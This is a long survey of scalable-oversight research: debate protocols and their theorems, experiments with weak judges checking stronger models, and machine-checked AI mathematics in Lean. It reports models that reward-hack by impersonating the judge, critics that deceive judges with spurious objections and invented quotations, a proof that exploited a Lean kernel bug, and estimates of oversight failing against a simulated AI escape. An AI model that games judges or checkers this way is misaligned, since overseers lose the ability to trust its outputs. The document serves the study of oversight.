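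*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares judging such an argument to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the author nor the reviewer can say where. Under the paper's new rules, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the author has to support those claims with tests.

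### Stability

B could use the same tactic dishonestly against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, B can state that exactly one is false. B is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so A gains only 0.1 by exposing the error. If each subclaim splits into ten more, B can reduce its error to 0.01 in the next round, and so on until A gains almost nothing.

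The protocol counters this by multiplying the payoff for an error of a given size by a constant ρ in each later round. This is enough if the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever B's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, B's probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. In the example, errors of 0.1 in the subclaims produced an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ has to be at least 10.

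The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the ones before it), which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if A can break down its argument stably and answer every subclaim correctly, its average reward for being honest is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever B does, where d is the number of rounds. They also prove that for every strategy A uses, B has one that limits A's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions A answers correctly, plus an error that can be made small by giving B more computing power. A therefore gets the most reward by answering correctly.

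A can lose with an unstable argument even when it is right, but B can still defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. A principal who wrongly assumes that an argument is stable therefore risks rejecting good work, but is no more likely to accept bad work.

### Weaknesses of the estimator

The limit on A's earnings is an average over many questions, so A may still get away with a false answer to a particular question. The limit also applies only if B adapts to A, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this in training by updating B several times for each update to A.

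B's best reply may also take a lot of computation. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The proof constructs B's strategy by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable B exists but gives no practical way to find it. The UK's AI Security Institute suspects that any such construction needs exponential time, and lists the question among its open problems.

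B also needs roughly the same knowledge as A. Irving acknowledged this in a discussion of the protocol and added that if A is a much stronger model, it may find arguments that B cannot counter.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a billion-parameter model to play the two roles on reading comprehension questions. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the equilibrium rewards and what this kind of training can learn. But their models were tiny by current standards, and they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of using the protocol's payments, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

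### Checking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. B picks a subclaim at random, in a way that depends on the structure of A's argument. It does not look for the flaw or estimate any probabilities.

In one example, A claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and A says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most papers don't, at most 49 do, so A is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If B checks one of the 66 at random, B has about a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If A says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create the majority. A random check might then have only a 1/50 chance of catching it, and B would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

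Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this reasoning to other kinds of argument. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of lies that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When A cites 66 papers, it takes 17 lies to reverse the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When A cites 50, one lie is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If B picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, it catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

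The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the assumption also depends on one data set being genuine. That subclaim gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from about 4 to about 5, so B checks the data set about one time in five. If B chose uniformly among all 100 subclaims, it would check the data set only one time in a hundred. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues correspond to the special case of equal weights.

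An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so prover-estimator debate and the new protocol accept the same arguments. In the new protocol, the parties first agree on a limit for ρ and on how subclaims combine into a conclusion. A then splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. A loses at once if its answers don't support the claim or if they make ρ exceed the limit. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random by weight, and A splits that one in the next round.

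If the current claim is false, A must have lied about enough subclaims to reverse the conclusion, so B picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the judge faces a false final claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates catch a false answer with more than 99% probability. With q = 99 subclaims per round, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, final claims. The number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ rather than with qᵈ, the number of final claims. Doubly efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but B would first have to search all 970,299 claims for the one to dispute.

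Honesty is a dominant strategy for both agents, meaning it is best whatever the other does. An honest A that can answer every subclaim always wins, and an honest B almost certainly catches a false answer if the agents repeat the debate often enough. This holds for each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues expect such an equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than one in which B has to keep adapting to A.

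B's role requires no knowledge of the subject, so for a majority vote, the judge could calculate the weights and pick the papers herself. She would then need no second agent and would not have to worry about collusion.

### The lower bound for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the parties can only query human judgement as a black box. They consider a fixed breakdown of a claim in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no final question appears twice. To be right at least 99% of the time, a checker must ask the oracle at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 63 questions, compared with about 300 for their protocol. The bound holds even if the judge can see the whole breakdown and B helps her honestly.

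The proof works by changing some of the oracle's answers. No matter how the checker distributes its questions, there is a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and each question has, on average, at most a 1/ρᵈ chance of hitting that set. A checker that asks too few questions will therefore probably miss the change.

The bound counts B's questions as well as the judge's. B can predict people's answers during training, as in doubly efficient debate, so people don't have to make that many judgements, but B still has to do that much work. If each of three rounds splits a claim into 99 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 99, and B has to examine about 951,000 of the 970,299 final claims to be 99% reliable. Better rules can't avoid this while judgement remains a black box.

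A might still find a different breakdown of the same claim with a lower ρ. The final questions might also be related, so that the answer to one reveals something about the others. For example, A's argument about the factors of RSA-2048 has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final claims, but Fermat's theorem refutes it with 2,000 squarings, because divisibility is a mathematical relation and not a black box.

Human judgement may have some structure that a protocol could use. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read that judgement like a program's code, as the methods behind IP = PSPACE would require, but a weaker assumption might be enough. They also ask whether B could exploit its own ability to solve the same problems as A, or the limits on A's computing power.

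### Which arguments are stable

In the company records example, A can support "yes" by citing one page, so ρ is 1. The argument for "no" is unstable because it depends on every page. No matter how A groups a million pages into subclaims, B has to examine nearly all the pages to be reliable. B can do this if it can read as much as A, so obfuscation is a danger when the full argument is too large for either agent to examine.

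Mathematical proofs are unstable for the same reason. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every one is needed, ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agents could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that every important problem divides neatly in this way. Many arguments in the physics debates didn't, because they were long chains of reasoning in ordinary language in which one error could invalidate the conclusion.

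Barnes raised this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. In her view, prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano originally described. The problem there was to distinguish false obfuscated arguments from honest ones of the same form, but the protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. The same objection applies to the protocol of Li and colleagues, which accepts the same class of arguments.

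Barnes sees two ways debate might still work. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Or someone might design a protocol that recognises when the agents would know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, a mathematician who understands a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed step in its proof is correct, even though the proof as a whole is unstable.

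The AI Security Institute expects most arguments in practice to contain at least one step on which everything depends, such as the interpretation of the question. The protocol of Li and colleagues is still practical with one such step, because it adds only 1 to ρ, as the data set did, but it is not practical when a split contains hundreds of them.

Evidence can also look more independent than it is. If all 66 papers share a flaw that the judge can recognise, B's first check exposes it. But if the judge overlooks the flaw in one paper, she will probably overlook it in the others, and more checks won't help. Replacing her with a panel may not help much either, since the institute notes that people's biases are often correlated. As with doubly efficient debate, the theorems don't protect against such errors.

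## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger models

Real judges make mistakes, so most experiments on debate measure how often a weaker judge (a person or a smaller language model) reaches the right verdict with help from stronger models. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

### Hidden text

According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tried a toy experiment with images. Two agents looked at a handwritten digit and revealed pixels to a classifier that received no other part of the image. The pixels they chose helped the classifier identify the digit more accurately.

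In the first studies with language models, the judge also had less information than the debaters, and answered questions about a short story after seeing only the passages they quoted. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these, debate still beat consultancy, but judges did little better with debate than when they answered alone.

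Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage on the stories also weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the measured benefit therefore came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three AI judges of increasing ability judged whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. They scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, where guessing gives 50%. Access to the document added about twenty points, while using a more capable judge added about two at most.

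Hiding a text from the judge is a fair way to model an expert who has no time to read a company's records, but a poor way to model a judge who has read everything and can't understand it.

Consultancy was sometimes an unfairly weak baseline, too. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A follow-up paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained a better-calibrated judge and taught a language model to debate against itself. As the model became more skilled, the judge's accuracy rose in debate but not in consultancy. This judge still saw the stories only through quotations.

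### One critic, with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge, a weaker model, the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model solved each problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic (the same model in another role) decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. The judge then had to say whether the solution was correct.

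The last column of the table shows the judge's improvement over consultancy in macro-F1 points, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
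| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The gap in solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain which judges benefit from debate. Qwen3-4B is further behind its debater than Qwen3.5-35B is, yet it gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when there was a critic. It summarised the disagreement instead of looking at the code. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on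 only five pairs of models.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't help as much as debate did, so the benefit of debate there didn't come only from extra computation.

But without the rebuttals, the judges who had benefited from debate still reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For a principal who only wants to label an answer as right or wrong, the answer and a single independent critique worked as well as a full debate and used less computation.

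### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known technologies. The judge chose between two statements, read Claude Opus 4.5's arguments for both sides of the question in three turns of at most 100 words each, and then chose again. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the technology, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

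The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the group started below 50%, and random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

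Combining judges' answers helped more. When the researchers pooled the answers of small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample.

AI judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had little room to improve.

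Panels of AI judges were more accurate when they combined different models. The researchers created disagreement by telling some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, perhaps by chance. Judges in these single-model panels tended to adopt the majority's view, and those in the minority switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

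### Training a model against a weaker judge

A judge who is right 75% of the time may be useful for a single question but dangerous as a source of rewards, because training finds the other 25%. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The training loop works as follows:

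1. The model receives a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It sees the problem and the written solution and writes a short critique, with a limit of 50 to 150 words depending on the experiment.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
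4. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A critique that exceeds the word limit costs the critic part of its reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge's weights never change.

The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model began slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

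Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its rewards kept rising. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a principal who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

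The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. With a limit, it often pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe similar training by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic deceived the judge with spurious objections.

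Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to invent quotations. Letting the solution's writer reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge. This extra round did not help the normal judge.

In another test, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell which solutions were right, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. Although the theorems guarantee that an honest agent can win, knowing the truth was not enough to win reliably in this experiment.

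### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that didn't learn during training. In these preliminary trials, the results were no better than with no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The group imitated training by sampling many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those that a weaker judge rated highest.

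On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic lowered their accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic reversed the effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further improvement. The study had only 28 questions, partly because generating the debates cost about $500 per question. Selecting among samples also can't show which tricks a model would learn from one question and apply to others.

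The group then compared debate with simply giving the model that wrote the solution extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

### How much the gap matters

Judge hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, could depend on how much weaker the judge is than the model, or only on how good the judge is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against a range of judges. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

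In Wang's experiments, models did not always take longer to fool judges that had a larger size advantage over them. A judge with 3 billion parameters, six times as large as its model, was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 training steps. A judge with 7 billion parameters, five times as large as its model, took about 90 steps to reach that point. How far the hacking eventually went depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start.

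With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't rule out that the gap between the two had an effect. Judges of the same size from different developers also varied widely.

The worst judge, with 1 billion parameters, eventually accepted every answer to the test problems, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

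In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, and compared each model's results with its general rating, which came from people's votes on chatbots' answers. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so ten steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 35% of the time.

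For a total gap of 400 points, the overseer's estimated chance of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% for finding a backdoor in a program, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate estimate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time. In the other games, an overseer who plays at random almost never wins.

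More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' ability made little difference. All these estimates come from straight lines fitted to the results of older models, so they are weak evidence about gaps larger than the ones Engels and colleagues observed.

### Training the verifier as well

In all these training experiments the judge stays fixed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) instead trains the prover and verifier together, so that they can learn how to question and answer each other. It proves that, in an idealised version of this game, the two form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and minimises its worst-case error. Ordinary training aims to reduce average error and is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

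In the main experiment, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. The prover was the stronger GPT-4o. Half of the programs contained a bug that typically changed only seven characters. In each of eight rounds, the models discussed programs, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

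The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, but part of this advantage came from a poor baseline. The lone verifier rejected too many programs at the start, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true label during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

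The verifier also needs correct labels to learn from, so the principal must already know the answers to some tasks and hope that the verifier's skill carries over to the rest.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could check, mainly to make the solutions easier for people to read. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But the prover sent only one message, which limits the protocol to problems in NP even in theory.

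Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) train self-proving models to give an answer together with a proof that a fixed, hand-written verifier accepts. For example, a model might answer that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and give 212 − 159 = 53 as the proof. The verifier checks the subtraction and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

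A mistake in training can make such a model fail to prove true answers, but it can't make the verifier accept false ones, because the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on the model. Guan and colleagues note that the method applies only to computations that already have interactive proofs.

### Predictions of the theory

None of these experiments with language models tested whether a judge needs only a logarithmic number of judgements. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge reads an entire solution and rules on its final answer instead of settling one disputed step. If the solution contains an error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, since a faulty argument can still end in the right answer. Guan and colleagues did count queries in their rewinding experiment, but they used a single prover and replaced human judgement with an image classifier.

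The evidence on extra rounds is mixed. Allowing a reply to the critic helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, it helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. Elasky and colleagues saw no effect. All three studies used the extra turns for rebuttals, though, whereas recursive debate uses them to split claims into smaller ones.

These studies didn't test the predicted harm from unstable arguments either. A direct test would compare arguments of equal length but different sensitivity. In the example from Li and colleagues, these could be a claim that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption and a claim that only 50 do. The arguments would also need to be too long for the critic to check in full. Competition problems and short programs can't reveal the effect, because a capable critic can check every line.

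## Checking AI-written mathematics and code in practice

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The company estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the computing cost of ten earlier results at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. At that price, a proof could easily cost less to produce than to have an expert read.

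OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. Three withdrawals in a day do not measure the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers by then. Most of the manuscripts were hard to read even for experts, according to an assessment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon.

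Spot checks wouldn't help much either, because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof.

### Machine-checked proofs

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a proof that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 came with some code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in steps so basic that a small program, the kernel, can check each one. The kernel rejects a proof if even one step in a million is wrong.

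Lean lets a reader trust the kernel instead of the author, but somebody has to write out every step. This used to be slow. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the agents could do it in 30 hours.

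In the interactive proofs and succinct arguments described earlier, the verifier does far less work than the prover, but Lean's kernel has to check the whole proof. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, the check took computer time rather than weeks of an expert's time.

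The largest test so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge released only Lean code, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code ran to 17 million lines. He explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A mathematician checking 20 pages a day would need more than 34 years to finish.

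In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified that the proof is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several different checkers had accepted the result. The check took about a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files on university servers, which also finished on 21 November.

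On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. AI reviewers can therefore refute an ordinary written proof quickly, but finding no problems would not have shown that the draft was correct.

Formal proofs also give some idea of what human reviewers miss. The company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine notes that all the errors were minor and correctable, so the reviewers had not let through any false conclusions.

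### What the formal statement means

A kernel can establish that a proof proves a given statement, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an AI system wrote that for every n ≥ 3 *there are* positive numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. That is true, since a, b and c can all be 1, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted a theorem called "Fermat's Last Theorem" would wrongly think the AI system had proved the real theorem.

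A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined carefully. The community put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly the same statement, so nobody had to understand the other 17 million lines.

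Other statements take much more reading to check. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and a recent attempt to state it in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement that Axiom proved about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it.

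That evidence guards against some mistakes in the definitions but not others. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition was too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than the one mathematicians wanted.

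The October manuscripts also show this gap. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena adds that people had not yet run all the necessary checks on many of the other papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

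The written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it can alter a faulty step without anyone noticing. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't rely on the written argument.

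Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result about whole texts rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one theorem's statement.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists welcome large-scale formalisation but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They warn that formalising mathematics badly would probably cause lasting damage.

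### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check some expressions inside a complicated kind of definition, and the disproof hid a meaningless expression there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

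A second, independently written checker, nanoda, also missed the problem. It did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that made it accept that expression. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because getting past both took two different bugs. Lawrence Paulson is more sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel.

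Two checkers protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger a bug in both. They protect less well against an agent that searches for an invalid proof both will accept. So far this danger is mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The principal writes a file that contains the statement without a proof, and the agent submits a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the agent's file in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do. It then exports the proof as plain data, confirms that the two statements and all the definitions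 they use match, and checks the data with several kernels outside the sandbox.

Breitner also closely supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own correctness. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes the proof, which shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs. He then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

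### Checking a proof and understanding it

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The kernels could check the new version in the same way, so nobody had to trust the rewriting. One such check, which Rubinstein ran with six kernels, took five hours.

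Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. Two days after Alpöge's release, the guide was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. No kernel can check whether an explanation is clear or picks out the important idea, so mathematicians have to judge that.

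People increasingly check and explain proofs after an AI system has found them. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total edge weight. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and described their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. At Axiom, human mathematicians write an academic explanation for each formal proof, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted the results.

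### Code with and without a specification

Con-leche is AI-written code that users can rely on without reading it, because its purpose fits in one sentence. It must never accept a false proof, and programmers can state that requirement formally and prove that the code meets it. Most software has no such specification. Its developers may want it to be fast, convenient and easy to change, and they often learn exactly what they want only when they see it working.

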